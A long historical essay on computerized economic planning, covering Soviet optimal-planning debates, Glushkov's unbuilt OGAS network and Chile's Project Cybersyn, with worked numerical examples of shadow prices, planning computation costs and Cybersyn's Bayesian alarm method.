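With the scores in the top row, steel has a high shadow price and labour has a shadow price of zero. With the scores in the bottom row, labour has the high shadow price and steel's is zero, although the country has the same factories and supplies. A factory manager who follows the shadow prices will therefore save steel in the first case and waste it in the second. Kantorovich called these prices "objectively determined valuations", but they are objective only after someone has chosen the scores.

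Soviet economists disagreed about who should choose what to produce. One approach left the choice to political leaders. Ericson places Kantorovich in this camp, with models that maximize production, or minimize its cost, for a mix of output that politicians have decided. Novozhilov's list of final goods worked in a similar way. In the invented country, the leaders might demand two tractors for every three batches of refrigerators, and the computer would find that 20 tractors and 30 batches use up all the steel and labour. This approach keeps the Party in charge of goals and limits the mathematicians to advising on how to meet them. The leaders might still learn something uncomfortable, such as that each extra tractor means three fewer batches of refrigerators.

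Katsenelinboigen's complaint about Novozhilov's version is that it skips the hardest part. If planners fix the quantities of final goods before the calculation starts, they can't use the calculation to find out which quantities would be best. (Ericson lists Katsenelinboigen alongside Kantorovich, but in his own account he prefers models that compare the usefulness of different goods.)

Nemchinov wanted to build the objective function from "rational, scientifically based norms". In practice, specialists would presumably decide how much food, clothing and housing people need. This would move some power from the Party to the specialists, although the Party could still choose them. Another weakness is that people may not want what the specialists decide they need.

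Viktor Volkonskii, another economist in the SOFE debates, proposed an objective function based on what users demand, with feedback similar to that of a market. Others took people's satisfaction as the overall goal. Both ideas threatened the Party's control more directly, because leaders who wanted tractors would have to accept refrigerators if that was what people chose. They were also harder to put into practice. Purchases are observable, but they give more weight to people with more money, and satisfaction is not directly observable at all. (The computer scientist David McAllester takes up a goal of the purchasing kind for a fully automated economy in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026).)

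Planners could also refuse to combine their goals into one score. A computer can then discard any plan that does worse than another on one goal and no better on the rest. In the invented country, this would rule out making 10 tractors and 10 batches, but it would leave the plans to make only 30 tractors, only 40 batches, or many mixtures in between. Someone would still have to choose among these, so the political decision would come after the calculation instead of before it.

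The Party's official answer was the "basic economic law of socialism", which Stalin proclaimed in 1952. It stated, roughly, that the aim of socialism is to satisfy people's needs. Economists later used it to argue for policies that favoured consumers. But the law was little help to anyone writing an objective function, since it didn't specify whose needs came first or how to weigh housing against meat, or this year against the next decade.

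Even a criterion that the leaders chose themselves would have limited them if they had to stick to it. Sutela, in *Talous ja politiikka sosialismissa* ("Economy and Politics in Socialism"), interprets optimal planning as an attempt to guide the economy by fixed criteria instead of day-to-day politics. Stalin's government had ruled this out, and Stalin declared in 1952 that planning and economic management were questions of politics, not economics. A leader who can change priorities every month has more power than one who must first announce a formula, and this was probably a stronger reason for resistance than any objection based on Marx.

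On the other hand, optimal planning was less threatening than the alternatives. Katsenelinboigen argues that many Soviet leaders liked mathematical methods because they seemed to promise a better economy without changing the political system. Market reforms would have given workplaces a claim to choose their own managers, weakening the Party's power to appoint them.

### How the dispute ended

Nobody won the argument about the criterion. Katsenelinboigen reports that models based on the usefulness of goods became more common among economists than those with fixed quantities, but Gosplan adopted neither kind. According to Ericson, its officials regarded SOFE's optimal plans as forecasts at best, because a plan was supposed to be a set of orders. They used computers to process information and looked at optimization results only in preliminary discussions. For the long-term plan for 1976 to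 1990, Gosplan built an 18-sector input-output model but never integrated its results into an actual plan.

There were also good technical reasons for caution. Ericson puts the number of basic norms in the Soviet system at more than 400 million. Many were averages for broad groups of products, and officials deliberately set some too optimistically to put pressure on factories. The true figures kept changing with local conditions that the centre couldn't see. Simplified linear models could therefore produce an exact solution to the wrong problem. This is close to Hayek's objection, and a better criterion for what to maximize would not have removed it.

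Optimization had more success on a smaller scale, though it's unclear how much. Planners used it to choose sites for the cement industry in Central Asia. Steel was another natural candidate, because planners had to divide orders for thousands of types of tube among factories that were good at different ones (Said, 2016, *Optimizing things in the USSR*). The state supply agency commissioned a computer system for the steel industry, and Kantorovich's admirers count it among his achievements. Boldyrev and Düppe could not establish whether the system's optimization model worked satisfactorily or made much difference to productivity.

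Official interest faded during the 1970s. Gosplan had set up a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s and reduced it to part of another department about ten years later. Gosplan's journal ran ten articles on the subject in 1972 and two in 1979, then dropped the heading. Kantorovich complained in the early 1980s that the number of industries making and using such calculations had fallen by half between one five-year plan and the next. *Communist Planning versus Rationality* (Kovács, 2022), which covers Eastern Europe and China as well as the Soviet Union, concludes that none of these countries ever gave optimization a fair test at the level of a national economy.

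The Soviet record is weak evidence about what an optimal national plan would have achieved, since no government ever carried one out. It is better evidence about whether a ruling party would accept priorities set by a formula. Several economists who had worked on SOFE, including Abel Aganbegyan and Stanislav Shatalin, became prominent in Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s. By then they were arguing for a socialist economy with much larger markets, in which the state would guide enterprises indirectly.

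## OGAS, the Soviet plan for a national computer network

Any national plan needs figures from thousands of factories, and in the 1950s Soviet factories still sent them to Moscow on paper. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed a computer network to handle the economy's information instead. According to *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters, 2009), Kitov seems to have been the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use.

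Kitov had directed the Defence Ministry's computing centre since 1954. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev about the need for more computers, and the Party's Central Committee approved a resolution to speed up their production. That autumn he proposed that the Defence Ministry build and run a network of large computing centres to serve both the armed forces and the civilian economy. The Soviet Union had far fewer computers than the United States, but Kitov thought it could get more work out of them by concentrating them in a few powerful centres with trained military staff.

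Kitov's report also sharply criticized the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers, and a commission from that ministry reviewed it. Kitov lost his job and his Party membership. Malinovsky, in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, attributes this to officials who feared losing power. The army also disliked the idea of sharing information with civilian planners. It is hard to tell how much of the reaction was to the network and how much to the criticism.

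### Glushkov's design

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, had more official support. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier, told him to start work on a computerized control system for the economy. The project became known as OGAS, a Russian acronym for "All-State Automated System". Glushkov dictated his memories of it to his daughter in January 1982, days before he died. He was bitter about its failure, so his descriptions of his opponents may be unfair.

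To prepare, Glushkov spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, watched officials at Gosplan make decisions, and in 1963 visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms. The statistical and planning agencies still used a 1939 type of mechanical calculator. He estimated that if they kept using paper methods, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

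The economist Vasily Nemchinov had already suggested building large state computing centres in the main cities. Staff from economic agencies would bring their problems to a centre, run the calculations and take the results home. Glushkov wanted the centres to exchange data directly. He had reason to think this was practical, because his institute had connected sensors at several plants, including a steelworks in Dniprodzerzhynsk, to a computer in Kyiv by telegraph.

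The network would have three layers:

- At the top, a computing centre in Moscow.
- Below it, 100 to 200 centres in large industrial cities, with high-capacity lines between them.
- At the bottom, about 20,000 smaller centres at large enterprises and ministries, with some shared by groups of small enterprises.

Information would go into data banks, which an authorized user could consult from anywhere in the network after an automatic identity check. Any terminal could also contact any other. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Benjamin Peters's later book on OGAS, contrasts the rigidly directed Soviet design with the flexible networks being developed in the West. That description reasonably fits the three layers but fits the communications less well, because a factory could have reached another factory's terminal without going through Moscow. Officials would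 presumably have decided who could see what, though.

Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments. Wages and purchases would be recorded as entries in accounts, which would make bribery and theft harder to hide. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, approved the rest of the plan but advised him to leave this out because it would only cause controversy. Glushkov sent the proposal to the Central Committee separately. The committee discussed it several times but never reached a decision.

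### One factory's order

The draft included mathematical models for managing the economy, but the commission that reviewed it removed the whole economic part. Officials then burned that part because it was secret, and Glushkov's institute could not keep a copy. How an order would have moved through the system is therefore partly guesswork, but an invented example gives the general idea.

If a tractor factory in Minsk found in March that it would run out of sheet steel in May, its paper request would go up to a ministry and across to the supply agency, and the answer would come back the same way. With OGAS, the factory's computing centre would already have data on its stocks, its output target and its norm for steel per tractor. The centre would request 40 tons from the nearest large centre, which might search its data bank and find 15 tons that another plant was not using.

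The other 25 tons would go into Moscow's calculation. The computer there would look for a rolling mill with spare capacity and work out how much more coal and ore the mill would need. An order would then go to the mill, a timetable to the railway and a delivery date to Minsk. When the steel arrived, the mill and the factory would record it, and money would move from the factory's account to the mill's.

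This might have cut weeks of delay to days. But the plant with the unused 15 tons would still have had the same reason to hide them, and the data bank would have held whatever its manager chose to enter. Comparing the mill's records with the factory's would have caught some false reports, but not those that buyer and seller had coordinated, as they often did in the fraud cases of the 1940s and 1950s.

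Glushkov might have dealt with this the way he allocated rooms at his own institute. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, he says his deputies spent six months failing to divide up the rooms because departments disputed how much space they needed. He then invented a procedure. A clerk kept a file of the rooms, the chief engineer set a standard area for each type of equipment, and each department got more or less than the average according to its priority. Every week a computer picked rooms at random, and inspectors tried the doors. Departments that used their space badly got less next time.

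Random checks are a good defence against false reports because people cannot prepare only the rooms that inspectors will visit. But the checks need to measure the right thing, and some of the people whose doors were locked were working from home or away on long business trips. The inspectors must also have no reason to protect the people they inspect, and local Soviet officials often had such a reason.

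### What OGAS was to optimize

Any objective function Glushkov may have written for the whole economy burned with the rest of the economic part. Elsewhere he described broad aims: coordinating production across the country, setting technical standards, distributing goods more fairly and preventing graft. In an introduction that e-flux excerpted, Peters describes the mission of OGAS as saving the entire command economy.

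The economists around Kantorovich had argued over who should choose the goal, and OGAS did little to settle that. The Politburo would still have set the main targets and priorities.

Peters told CaMP Anthropology that the designers of ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, imagined their nation as a single brain spread across its users. Glushkov's group, somewhat like Stafford Beer, the British designer of Chile's network, imagined a nervous system for the nation. A nervous system carries signals to and from a brain, which in the Soviet case would have been the Party leadership.

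### Four years of revisions

Glushkov presented his project to the government in 1964. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic data, was one of its firmest opponents. With OGAS, officials could have looked up a factory's figures without waiting for a report from the statisticians. Starovsky, the head of the Administration, argued that the agency had been founded on Lenin's initiative and was doing its job well, and he persuaded Kosygin that its information was good enough for running the state.

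The government then gave the project to the statistical administration to rework. Its staff began from the existing paperwork instead of asking what information planners needed. They had two remote offices, in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, count the documents that arrived. They assumed that each digit or letter took 50 operations on a mechanical calculator and would take 500 on a computer, and concluded that an office needed a machine capable of 2,000 operations a second, or four characters a second. Glushkov thought the exercise ridiculous.

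A new commission rejected the result because it covered statistics but not planning. Gosplan took over the job in 1966 and, according to Glushkov, made no progress for another two years. It then drafted a decree under which each ministry would build a system for its own industry, and the systems would somehow merge into a national one at the end. Glushkov compared the outcome to *solyanka*, a Russian soup of mixed leftovers.

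TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* lists Gosplan, the statistical administration and the ministries as the main opponents, and says that Gosplan and the statistical administration feared losing influence. Glushkov remembered Gosplan a little more favorably. He found its staff very helpful when he was studying their work, and he says its first deputy head helped him anticipate difficulties. Gosplan's staff may have liked the idea of better data but not wanted responsibility for such a large project.

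### A cheaper remedy

OGAS also competed with Kosygin's 1965 reform, which switched to sales and profit targets. *Glushkov and His Ideas* (Pikhorovich, 2022) presents the reform and computerized planning as the two options Soviet leaders had once it was clear that the old system needed changing. Both responded to a shortage of reliable information in Moscow. The reformers wanted to leave more decisions to managers, who already knew their own factories, while Glushkov wanted to get the managers' information to the planners.

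Glushkov told Kosygin that OGAS would cost 20 billion rubles over fifteen years and would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He said the first 5 billion would pay for itself within five years and the total return would be at least 100 billion. The economists who favoured the reform replied that it would cost no more than the paper the decree was printed on.

Kosygin understandably chose the reform. Glushkov could only forecast the return on OGAS, and nobody had built a similar system to base a forecast on. Some liberal economists also opposed OGAS on principle because they thought it would give Moscow even more control. The reform they favored had weaknesses too, but it was much easier to try.

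### The Politburo meeting of 1970

Soviet leaders became interested again at the end of the 1960s, when they learned that the Americans were building ARPANET. Glushkov begged the Central Committee secretary Andrei Kirilenko not to set up another commission. Kirilenko set one up anyway, with Glushkov as deputy chairman. The commission proposed a new state committee, Goskomupr, with ten to fifteen research institutes under it, to modernize government administration and build OGAS. Every member agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

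The Politburo made its decision about OGAS on 1 October 1970, while its two most powerful members were away. Leonid Brezhnev was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer turned on music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate its poultry farms first and think about a national system afterwards.

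The Politburo accepted a counterproposal that reduced Goskomupr to a department of an existing committee and kept the network of computing centres, but dropped the economic models the network was meant to serve. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted they might be making a mistake but thought the full project too revolutionary to carry out yet. Glushkov warned him that economic trouble in the second half of the 1970s would force them to return to the question.

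Two years later, Glushkov heard that Garbuzov had turned Kosygin against Goskomupr by telling him that the Central Committee would use it to monitor the economic decisions of Kosygin and his ministers. If the story is true, Kosygin helped to stop OGAS, which he had commissioned himself, because he thought it might be used to watch him.

Glushkov refused a senior post running the reduced version. He came to suspect that CIA disinformation had influenced the Central Committee, but gave no good evidence for this. Party congresses kept approving further research, but almost nothing came of it, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*. Glushkov answered "Ask him for a tank!!" when an assistant to the defence minister visited him in intensive care in January 1982 and asked if the minister could help.

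### What the ministries built instead

Ministries were willing to use computers inside their own factories. In 1965 the director of a television factory in Lviv heard Glushkov lecture and asked him for a management system. A team of fifteen had it working within about two years. Glushkov's institute then developed a more general version at a radio plant in Kuntsevo, and Glushkov obtained orders requiring 600 planned systems in nine ministries to follow its design.

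Only the Ministry of Machine Building really complied, installing at least 50 systems. It had started later than the others and had little of its own to give up. Most other ministries already had systems they did not want to abandon, so they officially labelled their own work "Kuntsevo" and continued with it.

Connecting these systems later would have been difficult, because each ministry had designed its system for its own purposes. One official quoted by The Digital Antiquarian said that one ministry decided what metal to produce and another decided who got it, and that neither would "yield its power to anyone". With separate computer systems, both could keep their power and do their paperwork faster.

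### Too few computers, too many products

The Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers in January 1970, according to The Digital Antiquarian, compared with 62,500 in the United States and 24,000 in Western Europe. Glushkov's design called for about 20,000 small centres, so giving each one a machine would have taken nearly four times as many computers as the country had. The best Soviet model, the BESM-6, was about half as fast as the fastest American machines, but factories made only about 350 BESM-6s in twenty years. When Glushkov began, the country made computers for scientific calculation but none for economic work.

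The amount of calculation was another obstacle. Nikolai Fedorenko, the economist who worked with Glushkov on the first draft of the network, joked that a fully detailed and balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years.

The Soviet economy had 12 million distinct goods, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), and planners drew up balances for fewer than 30,000. A balanced plan requires one equation for each good. The standard method of solving *n* equations takes about (2/3)*n*³ steps, so ten times as many goods means a thousand times as much work. At a million steps a second, roughly the speed of a BESM-6, the times would be:

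| Goods in the plan | Time to solve the equations |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5 hours |
| 30,000 | 7 months |
| 12 million | 36 million years |

By these figures, Fedorenko was too optimistic. But most goods require only a few others as direct inputs, and planners don't need an exact answer, so methods that start with a guess and correct it in rounds, as in the earlier example of steel and coal, would be far quicker. Glushkov could also have begun with broad groups of products, as Gosplan did by hand. The calculations in the table are therefore a good argument against trying to plan every product exactly, but a weaker one against OGAS.

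### Why the government never built it

Historians have mostly blamed institutions for the failure of OGAS. *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network* (Gerovitch, 2008) follows the proposals through the Party and government offices that debated and revised them, and explains the failure in terms of information and power. An agency that controls information has influence over everyone who needs it, so a network that opened its files to others threatened that influence. In a passage quoted in *a lost cyber utopia* (2020), Slava Gerovitch says that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a tool whose purpose the government itself decided.

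Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on competition. He argues that ARPANET succeeded because of well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers, while Soviet ministries and officials pursued their own interests with little restraint.

The two explanations overlap, and Glushkov's story supports both. But unrestrained rivalry can't be the whole explanation, since the same state built nuclear weapons and put the first man in space. Glushkov thought the difference was that the heads of those programmes had a patron in the Politburo and he did not. If Gerovitch is right, a patron may have been harder to find for OGAS because, unlike a rocket, it would have let one ministry read another's accounts. The ministries were enthusiastic about their own computer systems, which also suggests that they objected more to sharing information than to computers.

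A Furtherfield review of Peters's book calls his question moot. No part of Soviet society was officially independent of the state, so the reviewer sees no reason to expect that a civilian network like the internet would have developed there. This is a fair point about the internet, but OGAS was a state project for state agencies and did not need an independent society. The comparison with ARPANET is also limited, because ARPANET connected computers for researchers and its success is weak evidence about whether a network could have run an economy.

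The shortage of computers would have slowed OGAS even with full political support, though Glushkov planned to spend fifteen years on it. The shortage may better explain why the government didn't build the whole system in 1964 than why the Politburo kept the hardware and rejected the economic models in 1970. The political explanations don't show whether OGAS would have worked. If it wouldn't have, officials could have saved the country 20 billion rubles by blocking it, even if their reasons were selfish.

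### Who could have corrected it

OGAS was partly a tool of oversight. It would have let planners and political leaders see what factories and ministries were doing without relying on each layer of officials to report on the one below. But the officials it would have exposed also advised on whether to build it, and the government even asked the statistical administration, whose position the system threatened, to redesign it. An outside body with the power to install the network over their objections might have got further, but only the top Soviet leadership had such power, and Kosygin apparently came to see himself as one of the people OGAS would monitor.

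Oversight of OGAS itself received much less attention. Political leaders could have changed its priorities, and planners its models. Glushkov's recollections of the design mention no way for workers or consumers to challenge a plan or report that goods listed in the data bank did not exist. The burned section may have included one, and a worker with access to a factory terminal might have been able to use it for this purpose. But by Glushkov's account the project stayed secret until 1977, apart from brief mentions, so citizens had little chance to ask for one.

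At the steelworks, Glushkov had been more careful. A heat in the converter took 12 to 14 minutes, and workers tended to stop early and wait 30 to 40 minutes for a test of the carbon content. The computer in Kyiv advised them when to stop, which raised output by at least 10 percent, but the operator still worked the controls. Glushkov reasoned that no director would give a computer control of an expensive converter if nobody at the plant understood the machine, because someone would be held responsible if the steel froze inside. An operator could also see the furnace and ignore bad advice. Families could see when their local shop had no meat, but they had no similar way to correct the problem.

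Electronic payments might have given consumers some indirect influence on planning, since planners would have seen quickly what people were buying, though not what they wanted but couldn't find. The state would also have learned a great deal about each person from the same records. *The Guardian* alleged in the early 1970s that OGAS was really a KGB scheme to keep track of citizens' thoughts. Glushkov considered this a smear, and his own aims seem to have been economic. But whoever controlled the data banks could still have used them for surveillance, and he describes no independent body that could have prevented this.

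## Project Cybersyn in Chile

Chile's Project Cybersyn had a network for state-owned factories running within about four months, while OGAS never got much beyond proposals. A small team worked on Cybersyn from late 1971 until September 1973. The network consisted of a mainframe computer in Santiago and telex machines, which are like typewriters that send text to each other over telephone or radio links. Cybersyn's British designer, Stafford Beer, wanted factories to deal with most of their problems themselves.

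Salvador Allende became president in 1970 with a little over a third of the vote, promising to bring in socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, according to Eden Medina's article *Project Cybersyn*, which is adapted from the main history of the project, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Wages had risen sharply and consumption had grown by 11.6 percent in a year, so factories had to produce more or prices would climb. Many foreign managers had left, some taking their firm's records and even its order book. Workers' committees now ran many plants, often with an academic or other outsider in charge.

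Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency carrying out the nationalizations. As a student he had worked for the Chilean team of Beer's consulting firm (Medina, 2014, *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*). In July 1971 he wrote to Beer for help. Flores hoped that Beer's methods would increase the government's control of the nationalized firms and raise production, according to KoozArch's *How to manage a national economy*. Beer arrived in November, and he and Flores's team had a plan within eight days. When Beer presented it to Allende, the president wanted to be sure it would decentralize power, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy. More independence for the factories could easily conflict with the greater government control that Flores wanted.

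### Beer's viable system model

Beer thought that any organization able to survive in a changing environment has the same five functions, which he modelled on the human nervous system. For a state-owned industry, they are roughly these:

- System One does the work. Here it consists of the factories.
- System Two keeps the factories from disrupting one another.
- System Three manages the industry's current operations as a whole.
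- System Four watches the outside world and plans for the future.
- System Five sets policy.

Each factory also has these five functions, and the industry is in turn one of the working units of the national economy. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer's account of the project, the levels run from the plant up through the enterprise, the sector and the branch of industry to the whole economy. Each level should get only the information it can use, so, as Beer pointed out, nobody should send the minister of economics the daily output of a limestone crusher in Arica.

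Engineers chose about ten measures for each plant, such as its stocks of raw materials or the output of a process likely to hold up the others. They then agreed on two reference figures with the plant's management. "Capability" was what the plant could achieve with its existing equipment and supplies, and "potentiality" was what it could achieve after investment. The plant was supposed to telex the actual figure to Santiago every day. For an invented cement works that makes 80 tons a day, could make 100 with its present kilns and could make 125 with a new one, the computer would calculate three ratios:

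productivity = actual / capability = 80 / 100 = 0.80

latency = capability / potentiality = 100 / 125 = 0.80

performance = actual / potentiality = 80 / 125 = 0.64

Low productivity suggests a problem with how a plant is being run, while low latency suggests that it needs investment. Because these measures are all ratios, the same program could monitor cement, cloth or the share of workers who turned up that day. But the ratios did not show whether the country needed cement more than cloth. Cybersyn compared each plant with its own record and agreed capability, and had no objective function for the economy as a whole.

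### The telex network

Beer wanted to put a small computer in every factory, but Chile couldn't afford them. The national computer centre had four mainframes and offered him time on only one. However, the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. Factories could use these to send figures to Santiago and receive warnings in return.

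The network was working by March 1972. By October the system covered 60 or 70 percent of the state-run industrial economy (Beer gives both figures), though staff had not yet calibrated many of the measures. It isn't clear whether anyone ever connected the telex machines directly to the computer.

### Telling a blip from a lasting change

The program that checked the figures was called Cyberstride. Beer had already chosen a statistical technique for it when Alan Dunsmuir, who managed the programming at Arthur Andersen in London, phoned him late one night about a new paper. Beer stayed up reading it, and the next day they dropped the original technique.

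*A Bayesian Approach to Short-term Forecasting* (1971), by P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens, deals with the problem of telling temporary changes in a series of figures from lasting ones. If output suddenly falls, for example, it may recover the next day or stay low. An alarm that reacts to every dip will go off too often, but waiting for a long run of bad figures will delay the warning too long.

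Harrison and Stevens distinguish four possible explanations for a new figure: nothing has changed and the figure is within its usual range, it is a temporary blip, it has shifted to a new level and will stay there, or a steady rise or fall has begun. The program calculates a probability for each and revises it as new figures arrive.

Suppose the cement works reports these productivity figures, in percent, over six days:

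80, 81, 79, 80, 80, 68

This example omits gradual trends to keep the arithmetic short. In this example, the figure normally varies by about 2 points, one-day blips occur on 4 percent of days, and lasting shifts occur on 2 percent. Blips and shifts both typically change the figure by about 10 points.

A fall of 12 points is far outside the normal range, so something has almost certainly happened. But a blip and a lasting fall look the same on the first day, so the program's estimate depends only on how common each one is. That makes a blip twice as likely as a lasting fall.

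If the next figure is 69, a blip becomes much less likely, because it would require a second disturbance straight after the first. On these assumptions, that figure is about 100 times as likely after a lasting fall as after a blip, which raises the odds of a lasting fall from 1:2 to about 50:1. If the next figure is 80 instead, it is about 150 times as likely after a blip, which raises the odds of a blip to about 300:1.

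| Latest figure | Chance that day 6 was a blip | Chance of a lasting fall |
|---|---|---|
| Day 6: 68 | 67% | 33% |
| Day 7: 69 | 2% | 98% |
| Day 7: 80 | over 99% | under 1% |

The program also gave new figures more weight whenever it detected a change, so its forecast for the cement works would quickly move to about 69 instead of averaging the last two days with weeks of figures around 80.

The method was sound, but applying it to a whole economy was slow. Each series needed its own settings. In May 1972 the team took a week to process eight series because it had little computer time. In July the program was handling 30 routinely. By October, Beer counted about 400 enterprises in the system, which would have produced 4,000 series at ten measures each. The permanent version of the program printed its first results that November.

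The statistician Cosma Shalizi's critical notes, *Project Cybersyn* (2022, updated in March 2026), draw largely on Medina's book. Shalizi concludes that Cyberstride failed completely as an early warning system because its results took too long to reach anyone who could act on them. The delay also gave busy managers little reason to send in their figures. Beer had been comparing Cybersyn with official economic statistics, which he thought arrived about nine months late even in rich countries. Cybersyn could easily be faster than that and still be too slow to help a manager who already knew that a kiln was broken.

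### What Cyberstride left to people

Even with a prompt warning, managers at the cement works would have learned only that output had fallen and would probably stay low. If limestone was short, someone still had to decide which quarry should send more and which building sites should wait for their cement. A plan in Gosplan's sense, or Kantorovich's, would have covered those decisions. Cyberstride did not calculate such a plan, so managers and officials had to find other supplies themselves.

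This was partly deliberate. Chile already had a planning office that produced input-output tables, and Beer thought such tables were far too static for an economy that was changing so fast. Because nobody used Cybersyn to plan the economy, it is poor evidence about whether a computer can do so.

Cyberstride depended on honest figures, as Soviet planning had. Shalizi notes that Medina doesn't discuss misreporting, and thinks it would have become a problem if the system had become important. Chilean managers probably had less reason to lie than Soviet ones, because Beer's account mentions no bonuses tied to the measures. Always understating a plant's capability by the same proportion wouldn't have hidden a sudden fall, because the program looked for changes. But a manager who wanted to conceal a bad week could have reported the same figure, such as 80, every day.

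### The economic model and the operations room

Cyberstride mostly served System Three. For System Four, the team built CHECO, a computer simulation of the Chilean economy in which ministers could try out policies. It first ran in June 1972. By September it covered national income, inflation and foreign exchange, with separate models of light industry and the car industry.

The modellers felt they were still learning, and none of them wanted anyone to rely on the results. They had to use national statistics that were out of date by varying amounts. Beer proposed to fix this by updating the model every day with figures from Cyberstride and then running it ten years ahead. He later called this "a dream unfulfilled". Shalizi doubts that it was feasible, because the models described the whole economy while the telex figures described single plants.

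According to Shalizi, Medina's book never mentions a decision-maker consulting CHECO. But its simulations suggested to Beer that the economy was deteriorating too quickly for new investment in copper, Chile's main export, to pay off in time. He went to Europe to look for buyers of Chilean wine, fish and pig iron, but none of the deals went through.

People remember the operations room most, and photographs of it help explain why some socialists still admire the project. The room was a hexagon ten metres across, in a building that had once housed *Reader's Digest*. People sat in chairs with large buttons in the armrests that called up any of 1,200 slides on three screens. Beer avoided keyboards because he wanted workers' committees to use rooms like this.

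The screens in the operations room were not connected to a computer. Graphic designers drew every chart by hand, and staff operated the warning displays manually. Hand-drawn slides would have suited a diagram of how a factory works, which seldom changes, better than figures that were supposed to arrive daily. The room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973, three months late. Beer wrote that "of course it was not 'running the Chilean economy'".

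### The truckers' strike of October 1972

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners stopped work to bring the economy to a halt and prepare the way for a coup. Shopkeepers joined them. The government still controlled some trucks and needed to get food and fuel to the places that were running out.

Flores set up an emergency centre next to the telex room, with eight sections for matters such as transport and food. He also set up similar centres in the regions. In Santiago, 20 telex machines ran at the same time, and the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The messages contained information on where the government's trucks were, which roads were open and who was short of what. Officials used them to decide where to send the trucks.

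Beer quotes a senior minister as saying that the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without these tools. Beer also saw his theory at work in how two colleagues sorted the messages, sending urgent ones for immediate decision and using the rest to build a general picture. Shalizi sees no cybernetics in this and says that telegrams would have worked just as well. The government didn't use Cyberstride or the operations room, which wasn't finished. Any competent emergency office would also sort urgent messages from routine ones.

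The strike ended when Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet and made other temporary concessions to conservatives. Some later accounts wrongly suggest that the network broke the strike. Shalizi thinks it gave the government more time and a stronger bargaining position, which seems a fair estimate of its value.

The truck owners struck again in August 1973. Raúl Espejo, who directed the Cybersyn project, later recorded that only 10 to 30 percent of the usual trucks were running, but supplies of fuel and essential food stayed at their previous levels. Beer adds that those levels were already low. He attributes the steady supply to the many trucks and railway wagons that a normal transport system leaves idle, which the network helped officials put to use. This is plausible, but both men had a stake in the project, and neighbourhood councils and local volunteers were also organizing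 food distribution by then.

### A factory's time to fix its own problems

Beer had designed a safeguard against interference in the factories. When Cyberstride detected a lasting fall in a factory's figures, it was to warn only that factory. For each measure, the engineers and the workers' committee would agree in advance how long a recovery should take. If a cement works had four days to deal with a kiln problem and its figures recovered on the third, nobody higher up would hear about it.

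If they didn't recover in time, the computer would automatically alert the enterprise that ran the works. The enterprise would then have its own time limit, and so on up to the minister. Beer called these signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. A signal that got as far as the minister would be a disgrace, he wrote, because the managers at every level below would have failed.

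This arrangement keeps officials from interfering in every small fault and prevents a lazy or corrupt manager from hiding a serious one, provided the figures are reported honestly. Beer recognized that the system could become oppressive if the wrong people set the time limits, so he wanted the workers' committees to agree to them.

In practice the factories didn't get this grace period. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Medina found that staff alerted the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and Espejo "all at the same time". Medina suggests that a walk down the hall from the telex room may have been enough to remove the safeguard.

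Since every figure went through Santiago, the delay depended entirely on the staff following a rule. They may have had good reasons to break it. If a cement works stopped, for example, builders would want to know in less than four days. But a manager who knows that head office will see every bad figure immediately has more reason to send a false one, or none at all.

A computer in each factory would have enforced the delay better, because the figures could have stayed in the factory until the delay ended. Shalizi points out that the program would now run easily on a phone, so a factory could monitor itself. It would then need another reason to share its figures, such as a central office that could make good use of the factories' combined data.

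### Was Cybersyn decentralized?

Beer insisted that there was no intention to centralize the economy, and that the factories used a computer in Santiago only because they had none of their own. Shalizi replies that the computing was entirely centralized and that calling Cybersyn a decentralized planning system is "nonsense". They are partly talking about different things. Beer's design was decentralized in that it left the first response to the factory, but the staff abandoned that part, so Shalizi's description fits the system Chileans actually used better than Beer's does.

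Workers were supposed to help design the system. The engineers who visited each plant had instructions to explain their diagrams, build them with the people who worked there, and get their agreement on what to measure. Beer admits that the engineers didn't always do this in the intended spirit, and that Chilean professionals tended to be condescending to workers. Shalizi, drawing on Medina's history, writes that engineers decided what to measure, managers sent in the figures, and ordinary workers had almost no part.

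After the strike, Beer pressed harder for groups of workers to replace the engineers who modelled the plants. He argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than the people who spent their lives working in it. His colleagues held workshops at two large companies, where he says the workers quickly grasped the problems of production and organization. When he asked Allende in July 1973 how much control workers should have over the state-run economy, the president replied, "El máximo." By then Cybersyn had about 70 professional staff, many of whom regarded themselves as politically neutral. Beer gives no indication that workers had taken over the modelling.

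### Meters for public satisfaction

These measures would not have shown whether the public liked what the government was doing, so Beer proposed the algedonic meter, a dial that a person could turn anywhere between complete dissatisfaction and complete satisfaction. Groups across the country would watch a televised debate among ministers, with about one dial for every three viewers. An electrical circuit would add up the settings and show the total on a large meter in the studio, visible to both ministers and viewers. Beer left one wall of the operations room blank for the algedonic meter.

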